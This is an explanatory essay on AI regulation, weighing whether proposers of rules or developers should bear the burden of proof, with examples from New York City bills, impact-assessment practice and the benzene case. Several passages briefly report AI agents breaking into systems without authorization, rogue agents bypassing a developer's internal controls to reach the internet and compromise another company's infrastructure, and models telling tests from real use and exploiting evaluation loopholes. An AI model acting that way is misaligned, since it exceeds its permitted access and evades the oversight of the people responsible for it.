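# Who should bear the burden of proof about safety gaps before AI rules are added

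## What it means to carry the burden of proof for an AI rule

In debates over AI regulation, the side that bears the burden of proof has to show something and loses the decision if it fails. People who propose a rule may have to show that AI causes a harm existing law misses, or the company that builds the system may have to show that the safeguards already in place are enough. Legislators can argue about a bill for a long time without settling which side bears the burden.

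New York City had an argument of this kind in autumn 2026. City Council Speaker Julie Menin unveiled a package of AI bills in September and scheduled a hearing for October 5. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reports that the hearing followed a string of incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) broke into systems without authorization, including some belonging to federal agencies. One of the bills, Introduction 2601, deals with reporting AI incidents.

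The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, was doubtful about the package as a whole. Writing for the Chamber, Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, told the council to assess whether it needed the bills at all, since New York State had recently enacted the RAISE Act, a law on the most powerful models. The Chamber argued that the package could burden businesses heavily without matching benefits for consumers. It was milder on incident reporting, supporting transparency and wanting companies to have enough time to verify the facts.

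Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, raise the opposite concern about the same state law, the RAISE Act. The Act covers models based on the money and computing power used to train them. Matias and Zhang argue that such thresholds cannot account for agents, whose risk depends more on how much autonomy they have, where people deploy them and which tools they can use. On their reading, the law does not equip the state to monitor agents effectively.

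To put it more bluntly than either side did, opponents of a reporting duty say that nobody has shown a harm that current law fails to handle, and supporters answer that nobody has shown that current safeguards work. This disagreement turns up in many places. Both sides are talking about a safety gap, meaning a way AI could cause harm that existing controls would not prevent, detect or remedy well enough. Existing controls are the laws, regulators, company safeguards and industry practices already in force. Both claims can be true, and the council still has to decide what to do.

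### Four questions in one argument

The debate mixes four questions: who must produce evidence, who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, how strong the evidence must be, and what happens in the meantime. A legislature can answer each one separately.

A duty to produce evidence can be light. In June 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in the US House. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), it would require developers of the most capable models to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering them. A developer could meet that duty without convincing anyone that its model is safe. Courts draw the same distinction. The US Supreme Court held in 1981 that an employer accused of discrimination must produce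 a lawful reason for its decision, but the employee still loses if the court isn't persuaded that the employer discriminated.

The heavier part of the burden is losing when the evidence is inconclusive, as another of the New York bills shows. Introduction 2602 would require third-party validation before anyone may market, sell or deploy an AI system. If the validator cannot tell whether a system is safe, the system presumably stays off the market. Tomkowitz objected that this could work as a pre-deployment approval system, and suggested a risk-based framework of assessment and documentation, limited to high-risk uses. Developers would still do a good deal of paperwork under the Chamber's version, but an inconclusive assessment would probably leave the product on sale, which is much of the practical difference between the two versions.

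The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before a party meets its burden. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while most civil courts require only that a claim be more likely true than false. Legislative debates seldom name a standard, so "shown" can mean anything from a documented injury to a plausible mechanism. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard for regulatory action can lead governments to systematically neglect certain risks. People also disagree about which kinds of evidence count. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats prediction and analysis, grounded in technical methods and historical experience, as a proper basis for policy alongside observed harms. Accepting only observed harms in effect raises the standard of proof.

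Simple arithmetic helps show how the burden of proof and the standard of proof interact. Let *p* be the probability that a safety gap exists, given the available evidence, and let *s* be the standard of proof, expressed as a probability of at least one half.

- If the regulator carries the burden, the rule passes only when *p* is at least *s*.
- If the developer carries the burden, the developer avoids the rule only when 1 − *p* is at least *s*. The rule therefore passes whenever *p* is greater than 1 − *s*.

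The two arrangements give different answers only when *p* lies between 1 − *s* and *s*. With a standard of 0.5, that range shrinks to a single point, and it hardly matters who carries the burden. With a standard of 0.9, it runs from 0.1 to 0.9. A council that put the chance of a gap at 40 percent would then add no rule if regulators carried the burden, but would add one on the same evidence if developers did. So when people argue about the burden but leave the standard vague, their disagreement may affect very few decisions or nearly all of them.

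Real evidence about AI agents does not come as a single number, and a council may know too little to estimate *p* usefully. Neither side can then meet any serious standard, so the outcome depends entirely on which side bears the burden.

The wait for a rule can be long. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the floor of the US House, including one with incident-reporting and outside-audit requirements. Meta released Muse, a system for AI agents, the same month, and Matias and Zhang note that it quickly passed four million users. Under a rule like Introduction 2602, customers would instead have to wait for a system until somebody validated it.

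Governments can also take provisional steps without first settling who bears the burden of proof. After Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, the White House's AI task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for incident response (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

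### Why there is always a default

The default outcome is what happens if nobody proves anything. For AI, it is usually either no rule or no deployment. A legislature that does not vote on a bill still leaves a default in place, because companies will either be free to run their agents under the existing controls or they will not. A bill that fails for lack of floor time has the same effect as one that members studied carefully and rejected.

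Deciding against a new rule means accepting what is expected to happen without it, including any gaps in existing law. Policy analysts call this the baseline, and it can be described. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes the law in the United States as of September 2026. Public companies had to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of finding it material to investors. All 50 states required companies to notify people of certain data breaches. The Federal Trade Commission could pursue a company that misrepresented how safe its systems were. But a company that found alarming behavior in its own tests might have had no clear duty to tell the public if the behavior had caused no breach, no consumer harm and no effect on investors. The baseline also varies by state. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute,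 2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most powerful models that cover incident reporting.

Making "no rule" the default is a choice that needs a defense. One argument for it, which could well be a good one, is that a rule coerces people and the absence of a rule does not. Legislators sometimes make the choice openly, as when Senator Ted Cruz proposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025 (Gioino, 2026, *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*). More often, "no rule" seems to become the default without anyone arguing for it. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy reports from US states, found that policy discussions began after companies had already deployed AI widely, and that the reports contained little discussion of slowing or refusing adoption.

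Whatever the default, a legislature can make two mistakes: adding an unneeded rule when existing controls were enough, or missing a gap by adding no rule when they were not. In New York, an unneeded rule might make a shop with a routine customer-service chatbot fill in forms meant for much more powerful systems. Tomkowitz feared that the bills' broad definitions would have that effect. A missed gap might mean an AI agent breaking into a hospital's network after several similar, smaller incidents that no official had heard about.

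While the evidence is thin, nobody can eliminate both missed safety gaps and unneeded rules. A default of no rule leaves uncertain cases without one, so its mistakes are missed gaps, while a default of no deployment restricts those cases, so its mistakes are unneeded rules. How bad a given mistake is depends partly on marginal risk, which is the risk AI adds to what existing technology already makes possible. It also depends on whether the rule governs how developers work, as a reporting duty does (a process rule), or limits what they may build or sell (a substantive rule).

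The burden of proof for an AI rule differs from the burden of proof in an injury lawsuit. In a lawsuit, the injured person must usually prove that the defendant's conduct caused a harm that has already happened, and the court decides who pays for it. A legislature is deciding about future harms that may never occur. At a hearing covered in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), law professor Paul Ohm urged senators to adopt strict liability for AI developers. His proposal concerned what a victim would have to prove after an injury and left open what anyone must show before a system goes into use.

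### The evidence dilemma

The choice of default matters much more because evidence about AI risks arrives slowly, which leaves many cases uncertain for a long time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this problem the "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit and to which over 100 experts contributed. They write that the capabilities of general-purpose AI change quickly, while evidence about its effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early risk "ineffective or even harmful interventions", which they may entrench, while those who wait for conclusive evidence can leave societies exposed to the risks.

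Bengio and colleagues give several reasons for the lag. Pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a system will behave in use, or how useful or dangerous it will be. Developers have incentives to withhold important information. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed before deployment. Meanwhile, by the time of the report, AI agents could reliably complete some half-hour programming tasks, up from tasks of under ten minutes a year earlier.

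The report itself became outdated in the way it describes. It came out in February 2026 and draws on evidence published before December 2025. Merken and Scarcella write that in July, OpenAI said rogue agents had bypassed its internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI startup. That incident set off much of the debate, but a council member who read the report before the October hearing would have found nothing about it.

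The dilemma is also more severe for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence as robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. For risks that depend on future capabilities, researchers rely on modeling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. A demand to "show the harm first" is therefore much easier to meet for someone proposing a rule about break-ins by agents, who could by October 2026 point to actual break-ins, than for someone worried about systems permanently escaping human control. Two people may agree on who bears the burden and what standard of proof applies, and still disagree about what that implies, because they have different risks in mind.

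The downside of acting early, as the report describes it, is also a little broader than adopting an unneeded rule. A rule can address a real gap but fail to close it, perhaps because legislators wrote it for a technology that changed before the rule took effect. Matias and Zhang make roughly this complaint about thresholds based on computing power. Waiting might then have produced a better rule, but only if somebody was gathering the relevant evidence in the meantime.

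Requiring supporters of a rule to prove harm first is awkward for reporting duties, because those duties produce the evidence. It comes close to asking supporters for the reports before the rule that would generate them exists. Some evidence is available without a rule, because companies have disclosed some incidents voluntarily and outside researchers have found others. Casper and colleagues would make the search for evidence the first objective of regulation. The *International AI Safety Report* makes no policy recommendations, and its account of the dilemma is compatible with placing the burden of proof on either side. It says that acting early and waiting both have drawbacks, but leaves open which are greater.

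There are two main positions on that choice. One is that whoever proposes a rule must first show a safety gap. NetChoice (2026), a trade association of internet companies, made a similar argument against a Connecticut bill, saying that existing statutes already address AI-related risks. The other is that developers must first show that existing controls are sufficient, for instance with a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use). *Regulating AI* connects this second position with the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on those promoting a technology.

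## Stating the gap: what impact assessment asks for

Many governments already require officials, at least on paper, to show that a problem exists before proposing a rule. They do this through impact assessment, a formal analysis that a department writes before a decision is made. The steps are similar across countries. Officials define the problem, describe what will happen if nothing changes, list the options, compare costs and benefits, and plan a later review.

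In the United States, the main text is Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993. It requires federal agencies to identify the problem they want to address, assess how significant it is, and regulate only if they conclude that the benefits justify the costs. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews draft rules for the White House, still applies the order and cites it in its *2026 Agenda of Federal Regulations* (2026). OMB's guide to the analysis, Circular A-4, dates from 2003. OMB (2023) revised it, but Executive Order 14192 of January 2025 required OMB to reinstate the 2003 text. Executive Order 14215 extended the review in 2025 to independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which had previously been exempt, and OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) clarifies what they must do.

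These orders bind agencies, not legislatures. The New York City Council and Congress can pass AI bills without writing an impact assessment. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, assesses its major proposals under its own guidelines.

### Defining the problem

Australia rewrote its impact analysis procedure in July 2026. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Australian Government Impact Analysis Framework* (2026) consists mainly of seven questions, the first about the problem. Officials must give evidence of how large the problem is and what will happen if government does nothing. They must also name the current policies that have tried to address it and explain why those policies fall short. These requirements effectively require officials to show a safety gap. Australia has separately held back new AI rules until gap analyses of existing law show a need.

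Other governments make similar demands. In Queensland, Australia, the Office of Best Practice Regulation's *Identifying and defining the problem* (2025) includes a checklist that prompts officials to ask whether their evidence is anecdotal. In Britain, the independent Regulatory Policy Committee's *Recommendations used when scrutinising impact assessments* lists "Don't presume regulation is the answer" first. In *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), the European Commission says new rules should address genuine gaps and not restate existing law.

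Officials do not always follow the guidance. *Regulation*, from the Mercatus Center, a research center generally skeptical of regulation, scored how well US agencies had analyzed the problems behind their rules on a scale from 0 to 5. Average scores fell between 0 and 2, with almost no difference between the Bush and Obama administrations. Many of the analyses identified no systemic problem, or made a few assertions with little evidence.

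How much an impact assessment constrains a proposal depends a lot on who judges the analysis. In Australia, the agency that wants the rule assesses its own work, and a senior official signs a statement that it is sufficient. Under the European Commission's *Better Regulation Guidelines* (2021), a proposal needs a positive opinion from an internal reviewer, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, to move forward, though a Commission vice-president can still let it through after two negative opinions. The guidelines describe impact assessment as an aid to decisions, not a substitute for them. So whoever proposes a rule has a fairly firm duty to produce evidence, but only a small risk of having the rule blocked if the evidence is poor.

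The duty also applies only to proposals for change, so a minister who leaves the law alone never has to write an assessment, however many lives are at stake. Australia requires an assessment if, for example, a proposal is likely to change the regulatory burden by 20 million Australian dollars or more over ten years. A reporting duty that cost five AI developers 400,000 dollars a year each would just reach that threshold. Another trigger is an effect worth 200 million dollars a year, which the Office of Impact Analysis' *Australian Government Impact Analysis Framework Practical Guide for Agencies* (2026) equates to about 34 lives saved annually.

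Repealing a rule counts as a change in Australia, so it can also require an assessment. The United States now treats repeal more leniently. An OMB memo of October 2025 presumes that deregulatory actions are exempt from certain consultation and analysis requirements, according to the National Law Review. Executive Order 14192 makes adding rules harder by requiring agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for each new rule, even if an agency has proved beyond doubt that there is a gap in AI safety. *OMB Final Accounting for 2025 Shows Incredible Regulatory Reduction Results*, from the campaign group Americans for Prosperity, describes the ten-for-one requirement approvingly.

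### The baseline and the options

The baseline is a forecast of what will happen without a new rule. The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025) tells analysts to include policies already in force, relevant proposals awaiting adoption, and expected changes in technology and society. For the New York bills, the baseline would include the state's RAISE Act, companies' voluntary safety practices, and continued growth in agents' capabilities. The Chamber of Commerce's complaint that the council had not considered the RAISE Act was, in these terms, about a missing baseline.

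A baseline for AI is hard to write because analysts have to guess whether voluntary safeguards will last and what next year's models will be able to do. According to the toolbox, they should avoid false precision and consider plausible surprises. They should preferably quantify the baseline, but may describe it in words.

Analysts then compare the options with the baseline. Australia requires them to include the status quo and at least one option other than regulation, unless they can show that no such option is viable. Executive Order 12866 directs US agencies to consider not regulating. Listing alternatives is mostly a formality if a minister has already announced the decision. The OECD's *Better Regulation Practices across the European Union 2025* (2025) stresses using impact assessment from the outset, to decide whether to regulate as well as how.

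Analysts measure every option against the status quo, so its net benefit is zero by definition and nobody has to prove that it works. Any harm that continues under existing controls counts only as a benefit of acting, and someone has to estimate that benefit.

### Costs, benefits and missing numbers

Costs are usually easier to estimate than benefits. According to the toolbox, they often fall on a specific group, while benefits tend to take longer to emerge and spread across society. A company can say what an audit costs, but pricing an accident that the audit prevents is much harder. In an open letter from campaign groups, the environmental network EEB (2026) argued that impact assessments therefore give too much prominence to compliance costs and bias the result against protective rules.

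Under the official texts, a benefit can count even if no one has put a monetary value on it. Australian officials who cannot put a monetary value on the net benefit must explain why, identify the missing data, and describe the effects in words. Under the EU guidelines, benefits should outweigh costs whether or not they have been quantified. Circular A-4 suggests a break-even calculation, which finds how large an unmeasured benefit would have to be to cover the costs. In practice, ministers may still treat an unquantified benefit as zero, since a cost in euros fits more easily into a summary table than a paragraph about fundamental rights.

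Governments can also skip comparing benefits with costs. *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, criticizes the administration for excluding benefit-cost analysis from a core set of environmental rules for which such analysis had found benefits well above costs.

### When the evidence will not come in time

The 2003 text of Circular A-4 lets agencies treat waiting for better data as one of the options. If they do, they must count the costs of delay, just as they count the costs of a rule. Few other parts of the official guidance require agencies to justify waiting.

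Britain has more specific guidance on acting before the science is clear. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC guidance note on ‘using the precautionary principle’* applies where there is good reason to expect harm to health or the environment, but too much scientific uncertainty to assess the risk. The committee ranks three kinds of evidence for "good reason", in this order: recorded instances of the harm, harm from similar products or situations, and a strong theoretical argument. Break-ins by AI agents are already on record, while the argument that AI systems could escape human control would rest mostly on theory.

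The committee's test requires the department to show that it probably cannot assess the risk before it is too late to intervene effectively, so weak evidence alone is not enough. The department should also make every effort to reduce the uncertainty first. For AI, this condition could favor modest rules over severe ones. If a year of incident reports would settle how often agents break into other systems, the department has a decent case for requiring reports and a weaker one for banning agents in the meantime. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* treats precaution as a matter of degree, which is compatible with this approach.

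Precaution in this form lowers the standard of proof but leaves the burden on whoever wants the rule. The EU's emergency procedure goes further. In exceptional cases, the Commission may propose a law first and publish its analysis, including a definition of the problem and an assessment of costs and benefits, up to three months later.

Later reviews can address some of what officials did not know at the start. The British committee expects precautionary rules to have good monitoring plans, and possibly a review earlier than the usual five years. Australia asks for a plan to close data gaps while the policy is running. A proposer may therefore go ahead with incomplete evidence if the rule comes with a way to collect the rest, an approach that suits reporting duties well.

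### The AI Act as a test case

The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, went through this procedure in 2020 and 2021. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) sets out a chain of problems. Some AI systems create or worsen risks to safety and fundamental rights. Authorities struggle to check whether these systems comply with existing law. Businesses then face legal uncertainty, people distrust the technology, and national governments start writing rules that conflict.

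The point about authorities comes closest to a claim about a safety gap. Discrimination was already illegal, for instance, but an official who cannot tell how a system reached a decision may be unable to prove that it discriminated. This is evidence of how a gap could arise, but it does not show how many people were harmed. The Commission also had its 2020 public consultation on AI, in which 42 percent of respondents wanted a new framework and only 3 percent thought current law fully sufficient. However, respondents to such consultations choose whether to take part, and their belief that a gap exists does not show where it is.

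The Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected the first draft. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) records three main shortcomings:

- The draft did not explain how the law would fit with other AI initiatives, especially one on liability.
- It did not link the options sufficiently to the problems, and the set of options was incomplete.
- It left unclear how large the costs would be, and whether they would shut small firms out of the market.

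The Board also wanted firm reasons for the four practices the law would ban, better support for the list of high-risk systems, and an explanation of what would count as success. Most of its objections concerned how the proposal justified its rules as a response to the problem, which a proposer can fail to do even after showing that the problem is real. The Board did not list a failure to prove harm among the main shortcomings.

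The Board approved the second draft in March 2021, although it still found that the Commission had not justified its cost figures or given their sources. The draft's estimate of the one-off cost per application was €6,000 to €7,000 for meeting the requirements and €3,000 to €7,500 for verifying compliance, or €9,000 to €14,500 in total before recurring costs. The table lists the main benefit, fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights, as "Not quantifiable", so the net benefit could not be calculated. By approving the draft, the Board accepted that the Commission could meet its burden without quantifying the benefits.

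Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, questioned the assumption that 10 percent of AI systems would count as high-risk under the law, noting that the sectors involved made up as much as 35 percent of the European economy. The two figures measure different things, since most software in a high-risk sector may do nothing risky. But Voss was right that the law's total cost depended on the share of systems that would count as high-risk, which nobody knew.

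The assessment also missed an important part of the final law, the specific duties for general-purpose models, which power today's chatbots and agents. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include these duties. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added them during negotiations. By the Commission's account, the Council has never assessed the impact of its own amendments, and Parliament has stopped doing so. The rules for the most capable models therefore came after the stage at which EU procedure calls for proof of a problem.

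### A testable gap claim

A proposer can meet much of this demand in one sentence with four parts: the harm, how it would happen, the existing control that should stop it, and why that control would fail. The table gives the four parts for AI agents that companies connect to their internal networks. The incident is invented, but the disclosure rules resemble those in force in the United States in autumn 2026.

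| Part | The claim | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | An agent disables a hospital's appointment system for a day, and patients miss treatment. | Ask hospitals what earlier outages did to patients. |
| Route | The same model broke into off-limits systems at a logistics firm a month before. The developer knew, but the hospital did not, and left the agent's permissions unchanged. | Repeat the earlier incident in a copy of the hospital's network. |
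| Existing control | Disclosure laws and the developer's contract should produce a warning. | List every law and contract term that could require one. |
| Why it fails | The logistics firm lost no personal data, the incident did not matter to investors, reports under state AI laws go to officials, and the contract does not mention incidents at other customers. | Read the contracts, and ask officials whether and how fast they pass warnings on. |

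Opponents can challenge any row. The claim fails if standard contracts already require notice to every customer within two days. It also fails if the hospital's ordinary access controls would have stopped the agent without any warning, which a proposer who had thought only about disclosure law might well have missed. If the claim holds, it supports a fairly narrow rule, a duty to warn other customers, but not a licensing scheme for all AI.

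A vaguer version would be "AI agents pose serious cybersecurity risks that current law does not adequately address." This may well be true, but it doesn't specify a harm or a law, and "adequately" sets no measurable standard, so no discovery about contracts or hospital networks could disprove it. Supporters could use it equally well to argue for a reporting duty or a total ban.

The template favors familiar dangers. Someone worried about a kind of failure that has never happened can describe only a theoretical route to it, and may not know which control would apply. Under the British ranking, a theoretical route still counts if the proposer explains it well enough for other experts to criticize.

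### Marginal risk and the rising total

Arguments about marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds, also depend on a baseline. Suppose hospitals would suffer 100 serious break-ins a year if nobody used AI, 110 with AI under existing controls, and 104 with AI under a proposed rule on agents. AI's marginal risk is 10 break-ins a year, compared with a world without AI. The rule's benefit is 6 fewer break-ins a year, compared with AI under existing controls.

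People easily confuse these comparisons. If a developer shows that AI adds only 10 break-ins, then a rule aimed at AI's contribution can prevent roughly 10 at most. This doesn't show that existing controls are enough, because the other 100 break-ins might still justify a rule, though probably one about hospital security.

Critics object that looking only at marginal risk can hide a rising total. A developer may compare a new model with those already available, including last year's. If each release adds 10 percent, five releases raise the total from 100 break-ins a year to about 161, though none adds more than 15. The damage can also grow faster than the number of break-ins. If emergency teams can handle 120 a year, the second release brings the total to 121, and a hospital has to wait for help.

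The Commission's toolbox illustrates a similar problem with an example about cars. A rule makes cars 10 percent more fuel-efficient. If people drive as much as before, emissions fall by about 10 percent. If total mileage grows by 20 percent, emissions rise by about 8 percent (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08), even though the rule has worked as intended. An analyst who reported only the improvement over the baseline would leave out the rise in emissions.

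Defenders of marginal risk can reply that the trouble comes from moving the baseline. Analysts can fix the baseline, for example by comparing every new model with the tools available in 2022, and report the total risk beside the increase. This deals fairly well with small increases that add up. Analysts still need the marginal figure, because a legislature cannot tell from a rising total whether to restrict AI or pay for better hospital security. With a fixed baseline, though, they have to guess more each year about what the world would have looked like with only 2022's tools.

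## The case for making regulators show harm first

Some people think legislators should write new AI rules only if AI's marginal risk justifies them. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), Martin Casado argued that the United States should depart from its existing rules only once it understands the marginal risks of AI relative to earlier computer systems. Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. His essay defines marginal risk more narrowly than usual, as a new class of risk that requires a "paradigmatic shift in policy", so a doubling of ordinary hospital break-ins because of AI might not qualify.

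Casado's view has changed little. Casado (2023), in *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era*, had already told the US Senate that people were predicting the end of humanity with hardly any data. A later a16z podcast, *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used*, also favors relying on existing law first and says any new law should clearly define the marginal risk. Fortune (2024) reported that Casado admitted to an investor's bias at a conference in December 2024 and hoped that academics and technologists would inform policymakers in future.

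Some academics had already asked for strong evidence. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and 15 colleagues wrote that the evidence of risk should meet a high standard if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". They published the paper in September 2024, days before California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest models. Casper and colleagues, who criticize this line of argument, quote both Casado and this paper as examples of it.

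But the 17 asked for much less than Casado did. They never defined "highly committal", but the term presumably covers a licensing scheme and probably doesn't cover a duty to report incidents, especially as the same text favors transparency requirements and adverse event reporting. In July 2025 all 17 and three others went further, asking policymakers to encourage testing before release, protect outside researchers from legal action, and make major AI companies disclose more about their safety practices. They also warned that the tobacco industry had used inconclusive studies to hold off regulation. They now seem to want regulators to meet a heavy burden of proof for strict substantive rules, but a light one for process rules that produce evidence.

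### Restrictions on liberty

In a free country, people can usually buy or build a tool without official permission. The State Policy Network, a group of free-market think tanks, traces this freedom from the printing press to the personal computer and wants it to cover computing power. A government that forbids something can fine people or close their businesses, so it owes them a reason. This principle matters most to people without lawyers, such as a student with an odd idea for a program, who should not have to persuade a ministry that it is harmless.

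However, the freedom to use a tool does not include the freedom to endanger other people with it. If somebody else's AI agent takes down a hospital's appointment system, the patients affected did not agree to that risk. Governments already require companies to show that medicines and airliners are safe before selling them, and few people consider this a violation of liberty.

The argument is also stronger against rules that take away more freedom. Banning people from owning a powerful computer takes away a lot, while requiring a large company to report a break-in takes away very little. Every rule should have a reason, but that doesn't mean every rule needs the same amount of proof.

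### Harms without limit

Nobody can prove that an imagined disaster will never happen, so developers could never sell anything if they had to rule out every imaginable harm. Howell (2024), in *Regulating AI, Hypothetically and in Reality*, compares this demand to blaming a carmaker for failing to foresee that someone would drive a bomb into a market. Developers who release their models openly have even less control over what other people do with them.

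Attaching probabilities to the imagined disasters may not help, because nobody can check them. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people means 8,000 deaths on average, which would justify a very expensive rule. But an opponent can answer that the rule has the same chance of delaying the cure for an equally deadly pandemic.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more careful version of this argument in 2024. They concluded that published probabilities of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of past accidents, but there are no past cases of extinction caused by AI and no well-tested theory to calculate from. They still supported acting under uncertainty, and in 2025 they recommended that governments monitor AI failures and fund research to reduce the uncertainty.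 Narayanan is also one of the 17 researchers who wanted more transparency.

False alarms also support skepticism. Casado recalls that many people thought GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, was too dangerous to release, and that much stronger models were then used for years with little effect on security threats. He said in late 2024 that debate about AI's marginal risks rested mainly on hypotheticals. That was fair at the time, but the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 have changed that for cybersecurity.

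Waiting for evidence of the worst harms defeats the purpose of rules meant to prevent them. An essay in Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, notes that ideally nobody will ever have evidence of an AI catastrophe. The essay favors "if-then commitments", which specify in advance a dangerous capability and the safeguards a company must have once a model reaches it. Restrictions then depend on a test result, so nobody has to wait for an injury or agree on how likely harm is.

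Legislators can also avoid the problem of unlimited harms by asking for evidence of a specific, limited claim. A developer cannot prove that its agent will never hurt anyone, but it can show that the agent failed to escape from a specified test network in a thousand attempts. Supporters of a rule can likewise name a harm, explain how it would happen, and identify the control that fails to prevent it. This rules out most idle speculation without anyone having to be hurt first.

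### Early rules that miss

Legislators who act early may regulate the wrong thing. On the a16z podcast, one speaker argued that any rule about developing AI has to define AI, and that past definitions now look silly because the technology has moved on. On this view, rules about how AI is used last longer. Bommasani and colleagues had a similar worry about the EU's AI Act and a US executive order, because they saw no solid evidence for the computing-power thresholds in either.

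Colorado is a good example of an early attempt at AI regulation that went wrong. The state passed a sweeping AI law in 2024 and spent the next two years trying to revise it. In 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law on automated decisions (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*). Legislators in other states have also come back with more targeted bills after governors vetoed or derailed broader ones (Levy, 2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*).

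Colorado also shows that a legislature can undo a mistake, in this case with fairly little disruption because the main duties of the 2024 law had never taken effect. A legislature that is unsure how a law will work out can give it an expiry date.

Congress left the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 essentially unchanged for 40 years, although environmental groups had long complained that it was too weak. The worry that laws will outlast their usefulness is therefore justified, but it applies to weak laws as well as strict ones. Doing nothing can also be hard to reverse, because thousands of businesses may depend on a product by the time there is evidence of harm.

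### Compliance costs and large firms

Much of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed. A $2 million safety audit would equal 0.02 percent of annual revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion, and 20 percent for one that brings in $10 million. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that writes model bills for state legislators, argues that reporting and legal duties therefore burden small and medium-sized businesses most. Howell suspects this is why some AI developers don't mind regulation. Open-source rivals drop out if only a company with tight control over its product can comply.

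Legislators often exempt small firms. New York's RAISE Act covers only major developers, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to LexisNexis' *NY’s New AI Safety Bill & More* (2025). A bipartisan proposal in Congress also puts its duties on large developers, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

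An exemption can leave a gap, as Matias and Zhang argue in the case of agents. Large developers may also pass duties on to small customers through contracts. Still, the cost argument is mainly useful for deciding how to write a rule. It does little to settle which side should lose when nobody knows whether existing controls are enough.

### What the law already covers

Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses AI. The a16z podcast makes the same point about criminal, civil rights, consumer protection and antitrust laws generally, and adds that enforcement agencies should have the resources to apply them. If a harm continues because an agency has too few investigators, a new statute may do less good than a bigger budget. A rule that duplicates an existing law can also leave companies unsure which to follow.

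However, a law can cover a harm without preventing it. US federal hacking law punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization, but a developer whose AI agent did so unprompted may not have intended it. Even when a law plainly applies, it may take effect only after the damage is done, or only if a victim finds out what happened.

### The benzene case

American courts have dealt with these arguments in a dispute about benzene, a chemical used in fuels, solvents and pesticides. By the mid-1970s, researchers had shown that high exposures cause leukemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, cut the legal limit in air from 10 parts per million to 1.

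OSHA had little evidence about how exposure at 10 parts per million affected workers, and its own policy did not require any. For any substance that caused cancer, OSHA presumed no level was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and set the limit as low as the industry could manage. It did not ask for comments on whether the old limit was dangerous. Industry carried the burden of proof, and OSHA believed nobody could meet it.

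Companies sued, and in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the new limit. Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the main opinion, held that OSHA must first find a significant risk that a new rule could reduce. OSHA had to show with evidence that such a risk was "at least more likely than not" to exist.

Stevens based this mostly on the wording of the 1970 law behind OSHA's powers. It allowed standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces, and he read "safe" as allowing some risk. He added in the U.S. Supreme Court opinion that whoever proposes a rule ordinarily bears the burden of proof in US administrative proceedings. Congress had shifted that burden in some laws on toxic substances, but not in this one. Stevens also made a legal version of the argument about unlimited harms. Thousands of workplace substances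 were suspected of causing cancer, and he feared that OSHA's approach would let it regulate all of them at enormous cost and for little benefit.

The burden was lighter than it sounds. OSHA did not need scientific certainty or an exact probability, or have to wait for workers to die. It could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. It could also require air monitoring and medical tests below the legal limit, to learn whether it had set the limit too high. Applied to AI, Stevens's reasoning would let regulators impose process rules, such as monitoring and testing, with less evidence than they would need for substantive rules.

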